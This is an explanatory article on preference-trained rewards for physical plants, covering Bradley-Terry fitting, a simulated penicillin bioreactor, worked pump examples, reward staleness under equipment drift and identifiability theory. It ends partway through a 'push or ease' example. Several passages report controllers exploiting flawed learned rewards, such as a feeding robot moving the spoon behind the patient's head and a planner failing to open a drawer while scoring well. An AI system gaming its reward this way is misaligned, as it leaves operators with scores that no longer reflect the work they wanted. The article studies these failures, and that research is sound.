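# Keeping a preference-trained reward valid as a physical plant ages and changes

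## What is a preference-trained reward, and what does it do on a physical plant?

A preference-trained reward is a function that scores the behaviour of a controlled machine or process. Engineers fit it to people's judgements about which of two recordings shows better behaviour, then train an automatic controller to maximise the score. They use this method when they can recognise good operation but struggle to express it as a formula. It is called preference-based reinforcement learning or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to two independent papers from 2011. Most people have encountered it through chatbots, but researchers have also applied it to robots, drones and simulated chemical reactors.

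Equipment changes after people make those judgements, as bearings wear, sensors drift and operators replace parts. A reward fitted before these changes may then rank behaviour wrongly, and a controller trained on it will follow the wrong ranking. Engineers have to notice the error and then decide whether to correct the old reward or collect new judgements.

### The plant and its controller

In control engineering, the plant is the system being controlled, including its sensors and actuators (valves, motors, heaters). Its state is its condition at a given moment, such as the concentrations and liquid volume in a reactor or the joint angles and speeds of a robot arm. The controller reads the state and chooses an action, such as a feed rate or a motor torque. The dynamics are the rule that determines the next state, or the probability of each possible next state, from the current state and action.

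A reward assigns a number to each state and action, and the sum of those numbers over a run is the return. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the controller's rule for choosing actions, called a policy, by trial and error, usually in a simulator, until the expected return stops rising. The best policy depends on both the reward and the plant's dynamics, so the same reward can lead to different behaviour on a different plant.

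Engineers normally write the reward by hand, and it can match poorly with what people want. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues trained a quadrotor drone to fly continuous vertical loops. Their hand-written reward favored speed along a circle and penalized jerky commands and leaving the circle's plane. One person then compared pairs of simulated flights. In the 924 pairs where that person had a preference, the hand-written reward scored the preferred flight higher 561 times, or 60.7%, while chance would give 50%. That figure comes from a single annotator, and inconsistency in the annotator's choices would lower it, as would faults in the reward formula. A controller trained in simulation on 1,000 of the person's labels then flew the loops on a real 220-gram drone without further training.

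### From comparisons to a reward

To fit a reward, researchers cut recordings of the plant into segments, each a short run of states and actions, and show them to a person in pairs. One judgement that one segment is better than another is a comparison. The usual methods assume that the person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired choices from 1952. Write R(A) for the sum of the learned reward r over the n steps of segment A, its partial return:

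R(A) = r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(sₙ, aₙ)

where s is a state and a is an action. The probability that the person prefers A to B is then the logistic function of the difference between the two partial returns:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

Equal sums give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%, so the model expects people to be erratic on close pairs and reliable on lopsided ones. The reward itself is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters to make this loss as small as possible:

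loss = − Σ ( y · ln P(A preferred to B) + (1 − y) · ln P(B preferred to A) )

The sum runs over all comparisons. The label y is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if the person chose B, and ½ for a tie. A comparison adds a lot to the loss when the network gives a low probability to the choice the person made.

People judge whole segments, never single moments, so the fitting procedure has to divide the credit among the steps. The resulting numbers have no natural zero, because adding the same constant to the reward at every step changes no comparison between segments of equal length. A score of 5 on a given day therefore does not mean "good" in any absolute sense.

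Process engineers have also used comparisons to tune much simpler controllers. In *Human-in-the-loop controller tuning using Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2024), Coutinho, Castillo and Reis asked an expert to compare simulated responses of a proportional-integral (PI) controller, a common industrial type with two settings. The expert preferred the result to those of two rival tuning methods in three of five trials after 40 comparisons, and in all five after 15. The fitted function scored controller settings rather than states and actions, so every score depended on how that particular process responded.

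### A penicillin reactor

*Enhancing Control in Chemical Processes using Reinforcement from Human Feedback* (Gerold, Brandner and Lucia, 2026) applies the full method to a simulated batch bioreactor in which microorganisms make penicillin. The state consists of the concentrations of biomass (the microorganisms), substrate (their food) and penicillin, plus the liquid volume. The only action is the substrate feed rate. Biomass grows on substrate, but too much substrate slows the growth. Penicillin forms at a rate proportional to the biomass. The aim is to make as much penicillin as possible in a fixed time while keeping biomass at or below 3.7 moles per litre, so that the microorganisms have enough oxygen.

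The starting point was a deliberately mediocre controller, a neural network that imitated a model predictive controller (MPC). At every step, an MPC uses a model of the plant to predict its behaviour over a set period, here 20 minutes, and solves an optimisation problem to find the best actions. The neural network runs faster than the MPC but performs worse, which left room for human feedback to improve it.

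Gerold and colleagues cut 350 segments of ten minutes each from recorded runs and collected 2,133 comparisons between randomly drawn pairs. The expert did not judge every pair by eye. The team observed how the expert decided and turned the regularities into automatic rules:

- A segment in which biomass exceeds the limit loses to one in which it does not, and two offending segments tie.
- Substrate at or above 1 mole per litre counts against a segment.
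- A segment that starts with more penicillin than the other one ends with wins.

The expert judged the pairs of segments that the rules did not settle, including some where one segment had more penicillin and the other had more biomass. The expert valued biomass because it should lead to faster penicillin production later, so the preference is partly a forecast of how this reactor will turn biomass into penicillin. A network fitted to those answers encodes the forecast as a high reward for biomass, without recording the reason for it.

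The learned reward was the average of three separately trained networks, a common precaution against a controller exploiting the errors of any one of them. Gerold and colleagues compared it with a hand-written reward equal to the penicillin concentration minus the squared change in feed rate, with a heavy penalty for exceeding the biomass limit. They also built a hybrid reward that added a network's output to the hand-written formula's score. They trained this network on the same preference comparisons, using the combined score, so it had to learn only what the formula lacked.

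For each design, they trained 25 controllers from different random seeds, kept the best three, and ran each of those for 150 steps from 100 starting conditions. They later repeated this procedure for the learned reward, using segments of other lengths.

| Controller | Average return (best three where trained) | Steps over the biomass limit |
|---|---|---|
| Full MPC | 116.16 | 0 |
| Imitation, before fine-tuning | 96.36 | 3 |
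| Learned reward, 10-minute segments | 106.83, 106.48, 103.46 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Hand-written reward | 108.85, 105.76, 104.19 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Hybrid reward | 110.05, 104.32, 100.93 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Learned reward, 5-minute segments | 101.68, 99.20, 94.11 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Learned reward, 20-minute segments | 101.44, 109.21, 111.53 | 0, 171, 283 |
| Learned reward, mixed lengths | 108.37, 108.34, 108.18 | 0, 0, 0 |

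All three designs improved on the imitation controller, but the results in the table are not enough to tell which design is best. The hybrid produced the best single controller, but its three controllers have the lowest average return, at 105.1, compared with 105.6 for the learned reward and 106.3 for the hand-written one. Returns also vary by roughly 20 points between starting conditions. A more basic limit is that the returns are calculated using the hand-written reward without its penalty term, so they measure penicillin and smooth feeding. Gerold and colleagues do not report any comparison of the finished controllers by the expert.

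The effect of segment length is more informative, because changing it changed the learned reward even though the plant stayed the same. With five-minute segments, the reward located the biomass limit precisely but gave biomass too little value. With twenty-minute segments, the expert could see how steeply penicillin was rising and favoured biomass more often. The fitted reward then gave most of its weight to biomass, and two of the three best controllers overshot the limit. With ten-minute segments, the reward located the limit less precisely because one violation counted against the whole segment, including its harmless steps.

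The choice of starting states also matters. In *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026) compare only segments that begin in the same state. Otherwise, they argue, a segment that happens to begin at the goal wins, and the answer does not show how well the controller acted from a harder start. The bioreactor team's penicillin rule has this weakness because it favours segments from late in a batch, so the network learns that penicillin is good but learns little about how to produce it.

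### Three things that can go out of date

A controlled plant can depend on a dynamics model, a policy and a reward, and old data can make any of them wrong. *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences* (Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that keeps them separate. A model predicts the next state, an objective is fitted to preference comparisons, and the control law comes from optimising the objective subject to the model. The controller was tested on three simulated masses joined by springs, with a formula in place of the human judge. With 400 comparisons, the learned objective correctly predicted 99.4% of new ones, and the controller's average cost came within 5% of the ideal. If one of the springs weakened, an engineer could correct the model and leave the objective alone, though the old objective might no longer express what people want.

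In *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models* (2026), the dynamics model fails while the goal stays correct. A robot pushes a box to a target, and the experimenters shift the box's centre of mass with a hidden weight or lay cloth under half of the track, so the box no longer moves as the model predicts. *RoboAda* (2026) shows a similar failure in a frozen robot policy. Its success rate, measured by the same test, fell from 95% to 33% when the experimenters weakened the robot's actuators or added loads and contact forces.

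A wrong reward may not show up this way, because a controller can score well while failing the people who run the plant. It also undermines the obvious repair for the other two faults, updating the model and retraining the policy on the altered plant, because retraining would optimize the policy for the wrong reward.

Whether a person's comparison informs a reward or a dynamics model depends on the question they are asked. *RENEW* (2026) uses the Bradley-Terry model to train a dynamics model from comparisons. In its example, one simulated path reaches a goal in three steps by passing through a wall, and a physically possible path takes seven. A person may choose the first path when asked which is better at the task, but the second when asked which is more realistic.

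Some methods skip the reward and fit the policy directly to comparisons. A single network then encodes both the preferences and the plant-specific knowledge, so an engineer cannot replace one and keep the other. When Gerold and colleagues tried one such method on their ten-minute segments, its best controller reached a return of 112.19 but spent 1,857 of 15,000 steps slightly over the biomass limit.

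### When a reward counts as valid

A learned reward is valid if maximising it on the plant in its current state produces behaviour that the people responsible would still prefer. A reward is stale if it was valid for an earlier version of the plant but no longer is.

A reward that predicts people's comparisons well is not necessarily valid, as *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) shows. Bakshi and Bose fitted a reward to 300 human-labelled pairs of segments in which a simulated robot arm opens a drawer, and it agreed with 97% of the decided comparisons they had held back from training. A planner then tried 256 variations of the arm's next moves at every step and gave heavy weight to those the reward scored highest. The drawer opened in none of 20 runs, whereas the imitation policy the planner started from had opened it in ten out of ten.

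In the recordings, the arm pulled about ten centimetres short of the handle. Bakshi and Bose trace the failure to 55 pairs that the person could not tell apart. When they ranked every pair, including these, by the simulator's true score, the same planner opened the drawer in six of ten runs. Comparing recordings mostly requires telling good from bad, but a planner searches among many similar options, so the reward must order them exactly. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the general mismatch, in which people's answers train the reward to compare segments but engineers then use it to train a controller.

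The plant in that experiment never changed, so the reward was faulty from the start, not stale. An engineer needs evidence that the reward once worked before attributing bad behaviour to ageing. Falling returns don't prove that a reward has become invalid, because a worn plant may be unable to perform as well as it used to. The reward remains valid if it still ranks the best behaviour the plant can achieve highest.

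### How plants change

Drift here means any lasting change, slow or sudden, in the dynamics, the sensors, or what people want. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) also separates changes in reward or preference from changes in dynamics, and notes that deployed systems often face several of these changes at once.

Gradual wear, such as rising friction in a joint (tested in *RoboAda*) or deposits building up in a heat exchanger, can't be traced to a particular day because each day's data look like the previous day's. A sudden fault is easier to date. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) halved the gear ratio of one joint in a simulated two-legged walker, and the walker's reward dropped immediately. Within about two minutes of simulated time, the walker was walking again, though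 it still tripped occasionally. The simulator's formula kept scoring upright walking correctly throughout, which a learned reward may not do.

A planned retrofit, such as a larger pump or a new sensor, happens on a known date, usually with warning, so engineers can record the plant before and after and ask people for comparisons at a convenient time. However, better equipment can allow behaviour that appears in none of the old segments.

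Operating conditions can change while the equipment stays the same, as when a plant gets a different raw material, a heavier load, or a new season. *Personalized Building Climate Control with Contextual Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) notes that the season alters how a building responds to heating. These changes put the plant in unfamiliar states, and a learned reward may assign arbitrary or misleading values to states that its training data did not cover, according to *GIFT* (2026). Such conditions often return, so comparisons that look out of date in July may be right again in January.

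As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a reward on people's comparisons from a plant, aged that plant, and measured whether the reward still led to behaviour people preferred. Engineers have to learn from work on related problems. Orsula, Olivares-Mendez and Martinez (2026) came closest in *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots*. They damaged simulated space robots, for instance by locking a rover's wheel, and retrained the controllers against a reward predictor frozen before the damage. That predictor had learned from rewards computed by a simulator, not from human judgements. *PrefO2O* (2026) starts from preferences, but it carries them from one robot body to another instead of following one body as it ages. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) mathematically analyses a related error, in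 which a wrong model of the plant leads to wrong estimates of its hidden state, and these distort the reward learned from comparisons.

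## How can a change in the plant make the reward wrong?

A learned reward keeps the parameters it had when engineers fitted it, so it still returns the same score for the same inputs after a bearing wears. It becomes wrong because those inputs no longer mean what they did or no longer capture what people care about.

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* describes a controlled process as a set of parts that can each change over time, including the possible states and actions, the dynamics, the reward, and the observation function, which turns the plant's true state into the readings the controller receives. In an older account, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (Padakandla, 2020), only the dynamics and the reward can change. The longer list suits an ageing plant better because sensors and actuators also wear out.

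In both surveys "the reward" means the current goal. A learned reward is a frozen estimate of that goal, which engineers made using the plant's old sensors and old dynamics. Four kinds of plant change can make the estimate wrong:

- a factor that never varied in the old data begins to matter
- a sensor reading changes its meaning
- the plant reaches states that no comparison covered
- actions stop having the consequences people judged them by

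People's priorities can also change while the plant stays the same, and that calls for a different repair.

### A pump with a simple reward

Suppose a pump circulates cooling water, and engineers have fitted this reward to operators' comparisons:

r = −(temperature error in °C) − 0.5 × (power in tens of kW)

The numbers are invented, but the reward's form is common. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026), for example, uses a weighted sum of heating and cooling power and how many degrees each zone is outside 20–26 °C.

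For simplicity, suppose each segment lasts one step. Running the pump fast holds the error to 0.5 °C and draws 30 kW, so it scores −0.5 − 1.5 = −2.0. Running it slowly lets the error grow to 2.0 °C but draws only 10 kW, so it scores −2.0 − 0.5 = −2.5. The fast setting scores 0.5 higher, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 62% of judges prefer it. Suppose this prediction is correct.

### A factor that never varied begins to matter

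Now the bearings wear, and the pump vibrates when it runs fast. Operators know that vibration ruins seals, so they subtract a further 1.5 from their score for fast running. That score falls to −3.5 while slow running stays at −2.5, and only 27% of judges now prefer fast. The learned reward has no term for vibration, so it still predicts that 62% prefer fast, and a controller trained on it keeps the pump running fast. Any vibration penalty above 0.5 would have reversed the operators' ranking.

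The operators would already have marked down a vibrating pump on the first day, but every pump in the recordings ran smoothly. Including a vibration reading in the reward from the start would not have helped. Suppose the reward contained a term −w × v, where v is the vibration. If v was the same at every recorded step, the term adds the same amount to both segments in a pair of equal length and cancels. Every value of w then fits the comparisons equally well, so the data cannot determine w.

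*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a similar case from the video game CoinRun. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so agents could learn to run right instead of learning to get the coin.

A related failure occurs when people's judgements depend on something missing from the reward's inputs. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* with a simulated robot that feeds a patient from a spoon. A formula that took account of the food stood in for the human judge. When the learned reward had all the relevant information, a controller trained on it succeeded in 97% of attempts. When they withheld information about the food, success fell to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A controller that also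 lacked this information but was trained on the true formula succeeded 99% of the time. A controller could therefore do the task without the information, so the failures came from leaving it out of the reward's inputs.

In the penicillin reactor, oxygen is a hidden factor of this kind. The biomass limit protects the oxygen supply, but Gerold and colleagues' reward network does not take oxygen as an input. If the air inlet clogged, the microorganisms could run short of oxygen below the limit, and the network would still give high scores to biomass concentrations just under it.

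### A sensor reading changes its meaning

If the temperature sensor on the pump with good bearings from the earlier example degrades until it shows half the true error, fast running scores −0.25 − 1.5 = −1.75 and slow running scores −1.0 − 0.5 = −1.5. The reward now ranks slow running above fast, although operators who know the real temperature still favour fast as often as before.

A smaller fault would not have flipped the ranking. If the sensor shows a fraction g of the true error, fast leads by 1.5g − 1, which is negative only when g is below two-thirds. At 80% of the true error, the lead shrinks to 0.2, and the controller still chooses fast over the other speed.

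A constant sensor offset can be harmless. If the sensor reads 0.3 °C low and the temperature stays above the target, both scores rise by 0.3 and the difference between them does not change. A constant offset cancels whenever the reward is linear in the reading and the segments have equal length. It does not cancel between runs of different lengths, because the extra 0.3 is added at every step and favours the longer run.

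A sensor offset also does not cancel when the reward is nonlinear. Temperature error usually enters the reward as an absolute value, whose slope changes at the target. If the sensor reads 1 °C low, fast running appears to be 0.5 °C below the target instead of 0.5 °C above it, so its score stays at −2.0. Slow running appears to be only 1.0 °C off, so its score rises to −1.5 and it now ranks above fast running. Limits are vulnerable for the same reason. A biomass probe that reads 0.1 moles per litre low would in effect raise the reactor's limit from 3.7 to 3.8 moles per litre.

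Actuators can cause the same problem, because a learned reward scores actions as well as states. If the reactor's feed valve wears and delivers less than the controller commands, a reward that takes the commanded rate as input will score a higher feed rate than the reactor receives.

A retrofit can change what a reading means even when every sensor works properly. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a trial in a real home where the learning controller used the temperature of the air returning to the heating and cooling system. The controller acted through a thermostat that had its own, coarser sensor and often stopped the system early. Energy use was lower than the controller predicted, and its training data became biased. The experimenters had accepted the mismatch between the sensors to get better measurements. The trial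 did not involve a reward learned from people, but a replacement sensor in a new position could distort such a reward in the same way.

Not every sensor error matters, however. Saad Saoud (2026), in *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing*, simulated a building whose ventilation switches to a higher rate when carbon dioxide reaches 1,000 parts per million. At normal sensor drift, 2.6% of decisions differed from those of a controller given the true concentration. At eight times that drift, 7.0% differed, but air quality, energy use and comfort barely changed. The simulated building was not calibrated to a real one, and its sensors drifted at random in either direction, whereas the pump's fault always pushes the reward the same way, so its effects are less likely to average out.

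New comparisons may not expose a faulty sensor. If operators judge the pump from charts of that sensor's readings, their answers will contain the same error as the reward.

### The plant reaches states that no comparison covered

Suppose the old pump was never strong enough to cool the water below the target temperature. Every old comparison then fits both the rule "closer to the target is better" and the rule "colder is better". Engineers then install a larger pump, which can cool the water well below the target. If the network learned the second rule, the controller will now overcool the plant and receive a high reward for doing so.

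Something similar happened to the feeding robot in another of Tien and colleagues' experiments. They fitted a reward to 52,326 comparisons, and it ranked 97.6% of unseen pairs correctly. In most recordings the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the reward network could use the signed difference between their positions instead of the distance between them. That difference keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth, and the robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the patient's head and even behind it. It succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for a controller trained on the true reward formula.

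A learned reward can be wrong even if the plant doesn't change, because training a controller shifts which states it visits. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low enough expected error on test data guarantees a good policy, but that for any fixed level of error, some realistic sets of data allow a bad one. A change in the plant adds a second shift, so a test score from the old plant is even weaker evidence that the reward will produce a good policy.

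Good operation before the change can widen the gap. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze rewards learned from computer-generated comparisons and used them to train new controllers from scratch for a simulated running robot. The longer the original controller had trained between rounds of comparisons, the better it ran, but the worse the new controllers did. They suspect that the recordings contained too little poor running for the reward to guide an untrained controller. A newly damaged plant may have a similar problem, since its controller has to recover from bad states that recordings of good operation seldom show.

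### Actions stop having the consequences people expected

A change in the plant can make the reward wrong even when every sensor is accurate and every state is familiar, because people judge a segment partly by where it seems to be heading.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of two short segments of a fast-moving car. In one, the car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, it avoids a crash and only scrapes the wall. Only the scraping car loses reward during its segment, so the sum of rewards favours the car that is about to crash. They expect most people to choose the scrape. When they collected human comparisons in a simulated grid world, a model based on how far the actions departed from the best ones predicted people's choices better than the sum of rewards did.

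Someone who judges a car's approach to a wall is predicting what will happen next, and that prediction depends on the car's dynamics. If the car is fitted with much stronger brakes, the same approach may be harmless, but a reward fitted to the old answers would still penalise it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that fitting a reward to judgements like this estimates the advantage rather than a reward. The advantage measures how much worse an action is than the best available one, counting later consequences.

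The penicillin expert favoured biomass because of a similar forecast. If the culture degenerated and each unit of biomass made penicillin half as fast, extra biomass would be worth less, but the network would still score it as highly. The reward fitted to twenty-minute segments would probably be affected most, because it gave the most weight to biomass.

### When people's priorities change instead

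A change in electricity prices can make a reward wrong even when the pump hasn't changed. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) gives a typical building reward that multiplies the power used by the current tariff, so it adjusts when the price changes. The pump's reward doesn't adjust, because its fitted weight of 0.5 reflects the old price.

Suppose the price doubles and operators double the weight they put on power. They now value fast running at −0.5 − 3.0 = −3.5 and slow running at −2.0 − 1.0 = −3.0, so 38% prefer fast running.

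| Situation | Learned reward: fast, slow | Predicted share preferring fast | Actual share preferring fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pump | −2.0, −2.5 | 62% | 62% |
| Worn bearings | −2.0, −2.5 | 62% | 27% |
| Sensor shows half the error | −1.75, −1.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Electricity price doubles | −2.0, −2.5 | 62% | 38% |

The actual shares assume that judges know the true temperature and follow the Bradley-Terry model.

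Worn bearings and higher electricity prices look the same in the table because in both cases operators stop preferring fast running while its reward stays high. If the bearings have worn, operators would still choose fast running for a pump in good condition. The old comparisons remain correct for that pump, and the reward needs an extra term for vibration. If electricity prices have risen, operators would judge even the old recordings differently, so the weight on power has to change. Engineers can use this difference to design an experiment that tells the two causes apart.

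The faulty sensor is also easy to confuse with a rise in electricity prices because halving the temperature error has the same effect on the ranking as doubling the weight on power. The controller with the bad sensor therefore behaves just as operators would want if electricity cost twice as much. Someone who looked only at its behaviour might conclude that the reward put too much weight on saving energy, and reduce that weight instead of replacing the sensor.

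When Saad Saoud varied the weights on air quality, energy and comfort in simulated buildings, the ranking of the ventilation controllers also changed, although the buildings stayed the same. *Controllable AI* (2026), which deals with generative models, describes stale rewards mainly as the result of preferences that drift over time. That description leaves out changes in the plant itself, such as a worn bearing.

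### Why relearning the dynamics is not enough

Updating the dynamics model improves a controller's predictions of what each action will do, but the controller still scores those predictions with the old reward.

A controller can make the wrong choice even when its model's prediction error is zero. On the worn pump, a perfect model predicts the temperature, power and vibration correctly, but the controller compares rewards of −2.0 and −2.5 and runs the pump fast. With the faulty sensor, a model trained on the sensor's readings can learn to predict them perfectly, and the controller still runs the pump slowly. More effective training would only make the wrong choice more certain. The feeding robot's learned reward gave the faulty controller an average score of 277 and the good one 124, so the training algorithm had succeeded in maximizing that reward.

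Relearning can even create a new error. When Orsula and colleagues retrained the damaged space robots against a frozen reward predictor, the robots recovered at first, but their performance then became erratic and declined, especially in the spacecraft and assembly tasks. Robots that still received the true reward performed almost as well as ones retrained from scratch. Orsula and colleagues suggest that updating the dynamics model probably changed the internal representation of the robot's state, which the frozen predictor uses as its input. Like the pump's reward with a faulty sensor, the predictor was then relying on misleading inputs, but here the software update had changed what they meant.

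## Which learned rewards should survive a change in the dynamics?

Whether an old reward still ranks behaviour correctly on a changed plant depends partly on how tightly the old data constrained it. Two rewards can fit every comparison people made and lead to the same behaviour on the old plant, but to opposite behaviour once the dynamics change. Statisticians call this partial identifiability. The data narrow the reward to a set of candidates, and more data of the same kind cannot narrow it to one.

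*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out which candidate rewards remain possible for several common kinds of data. It treats the ambiguity as harmless if every candidate gives the same result in its intended use. For an ageing plant, every candidate must therefore lead to the same best policy on the plant as it is now, which may differ from the plant in the recordings.

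The analysis assumes infinite data and a plant with finitely many states and actions. The reward r(s, a, s′) may depend on the next state s′ as well as the state s and action a. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

### What comparisons can settle

Suppose people compare all possible segments, of any length, and choose according to the Bradley-Terry model applied to partial returns. Skalse and colleagues proved that their answers then fix the reward of every transition the plant can make, where a transition is one step from s to s′ under action a. The proof compares a single transition with an empty segment, whose partial return is 0. If a fraction P of the answers favour the transition, then

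r(s, a, s′) = ln( P / (1 − P) )

A transition that people prefer 73% of the time therefore has a reward of 1. If people are more or less erratic than the model assumes, every reward is multiplied by the same positive number, which does not change the best policy.

The learned reward remains undetermined only for transitions that were impossible on the old plant. Wear that only changes the odds of familiar transitions should therefore leave the reward valid, provided its inputs include everything people care about. For example, a valve that used to stick once in a thousand openings may now stick once in ten, but people have already judged recordings of a stuck valve, so the controller only needs the new odds. A retrofit that makes new transitions possible may make the reward invalid, because people's earlier answers are consistent with any score for those transitions.

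Real comparisons reveal less than this, because nobody can watch an empty recording and the usual methods compare segments of equal length. Such comparisons can't determine whether a constant has been added to the reward at every step. Knox and colleagues show in their 2022 paper that this constant can reverse a task. A robot that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal will hurry. If the reward at every step rises by 2, the robot earns 1 point per step and does best by never reaching the goal.

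Wear can expose this fault by making a plant trip and shut down early, so that run lengths vary. If the learned reward happens to be negative at every step, a run that trips early may then get a higher total than one that continues, because it adds up fewer negative rewards.

The noise in people's answers also matters, because the size of a difference in reward can be inferred from the size of the majority. If people never made errors, their answers would show only the order of their preferences. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, but would be worth −0.5 if the prize were 9. Error-free judges would rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases. A controller needs the sizes of the differences to decide when worsening odds make a risk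 no longer worthwhile.

People may instead compare whole runs that begin in the plant's normal starting states. Skalse and colleagues proved that even infinitely many such comparisons cannot rule out a reward that differs from the true one by

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is any function of the state with the same value at every starting state. Arriving in a state adds its Φ and leaving subtracts it, so over a whole run the terms cancel, apart from a constant that all runs share. Researchers call this adjustment potential shaping. It preserves the best policies under any dynamics, so it does no harm on a worn plant.

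Whole runs also contain no information about transitions that the old plant could never reach from a normal start. If corrosion or a failed safety device makes these transitions possible, a reward fitted to whole runs may give them any score.

### What long-run values leave open

The long-run value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Some data, such as expert demonstrations, depend on the reward only through these values, because an expert chooses actions for both their immediate reward and the rewards that follow.

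Many rewards produce the same long-run values on a given plant. A reward r′ does so whenever its average over the next states equals that of r:

Σ p_old(s′ | s, a) · r′(s, a, s′) = Σ p_old(s′ | s, a) · r(s, a, s′)

Here p_old(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the old plant moves to s′, and the sums run over all next states.

This freedom removes any guarantee about a changed plant. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for any choice of numbers L(s, a) at the states and actions where the new dynamics differ from the old, some reward fits the old data perfectly and averages exactly L(s, a) at each of them on the new plant. For each such state and action, the unknown rewards must satisfy two linear equations, one with the old probabilities and one with the new. These equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

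Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot on a slippery grid. The action "right" moves it right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other actions slip in the same way. Suppose one reward gives 1 for each of these three landings, while another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal. Both give the opposite values for the corresponding landings on the left. Under either reward, "right" averages 1 and "left" averages −1, so the robot's behaviour on the slippery grid can't distinguish them. On a grid with good grip, "right" always lands directly to the right, and the two rewards favour opposite directions.

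Skalse and Abate also proved that the worst case is as bad after a small change in the dynamics as after a large one. After any change at all, the rewards that fit the old data include some that are as far apart as their measure of distance allows. But a fitting procedure need not choose one of these. On the slippery grid, for example, the second reward is contrived, and a procedure that favours simple rewards would probably choose the first.

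A reward with only the state and action as inputs, like the r(s, a) used for most of the examples so far, cannot vary with the next state. This rules out the construction in the proof, but the definitions still leave some freedom. On the old plant, the reward

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E_old[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

ranks the actions in each state exactly as r does, where E_old is the average over next states under the old dynamics. On a changed plant, r′ differs from harmless potential shaping by γ · (E_old[Φ(s′)] − E_new[Φ(s′)]). For a given Φ, this error is small if actions still lead to nearly the same places.

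### Do people judge outcomes or decisions?

Comparisons can reveal the reward of individual transitions if people choose by partial return. If people instead judge the quality of decisions, their comparisons depend on long-run values, as demonstrations do, and leave the same parts of the reward undetermined.

Knox and colleagues formalised judgement by decisions using the advantage:

advantage(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

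V(s) is the highest long-run value available in state s, so the best action has an advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative advantage. The probability of preferring a segment is still a logistic function, but it now depends on the difference between the two segments' summed advantages instead of their partial returns.

The grid-world test mentioned earlier used 1,812 comparisons from 50 online participants, who watched a delivery van. The van lost a point or two per step, depending on the road surface, gained 50 for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. The participants had first learned these rules and driven the van themselves. The average loss per comparison (lower is better) was 0.57 for the advantage model, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people actually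 made, so neither model predicted individual answers well.

In a second check that supports the same conclusion, people shown pairs with the same difference in partial return tended to prefer the segment in which the van's prospects improved more from start to end. But the participants knew how the van moved and what counted as success. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either outcomes or decisions, and that training and the interface influence which they judge. Experienced operators may well look ahead, as the penicillin expert did in favouring biomass.

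Engineers who fit a partial-return model to judgements of decisions learn roughly the advantage. Knox and colleagues proved in 2023 that if the highest reward available in every state is 0, a policy is optimal exactly when it always takes an action with reward 0. No run can total more than 0, and always taking such an action achieves 0, so a controller never gains by accepting a negative reward now for the sake of something later. Exact advantages, used as a reward, meet this condition.

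The theorem helps to explain why the standard method often works on an unchanged plant even if people don't judge by partial return. But its proof doesn't depend on the dynamics, so if engineers use the old plant's exact advantages as the reward and retrain on the changed plant, the best policy will still be the old plant's best policy, however accurate the new dynamics model is. This is a deduction from the theorem, not an experimental finding. It also follows from the formula for r′, which gives the old plant's advantage when Φ is the old plant's V.

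A fitted network only approximates the advantage, so its highest output in a state may be slightly above or below 0. Knox and colleagues found that the effect of such errors depends on loops, segments that start and end in the same state. If the rewards around a loop add up to more than 0, a controller can gain by repeating it forever. Retraining might then produce a policy that suits neither the old plant nor the new one. The deduction also covers only states and actions that the old plant had, so it can't predict what a controller will do with new equipment.

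### Push or ease

In this example with invented numbers, a machine works in cycles of two steps. In the first step, the controller chooses "push", which earns a reward of 3, or "ease", which earns 2. In the second, the machine rests and earns 0. Some recordings also show the machine under repair after an unrelated electrical fault, and each repair step has a reward of −4. Rewards are not discounted.

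Push earns 1 more than ease and both lead to rest, so push has an advantage of 0 and ease has an advantage of −1. Rest and repair each allow only one action, so that action's advantage is 0.

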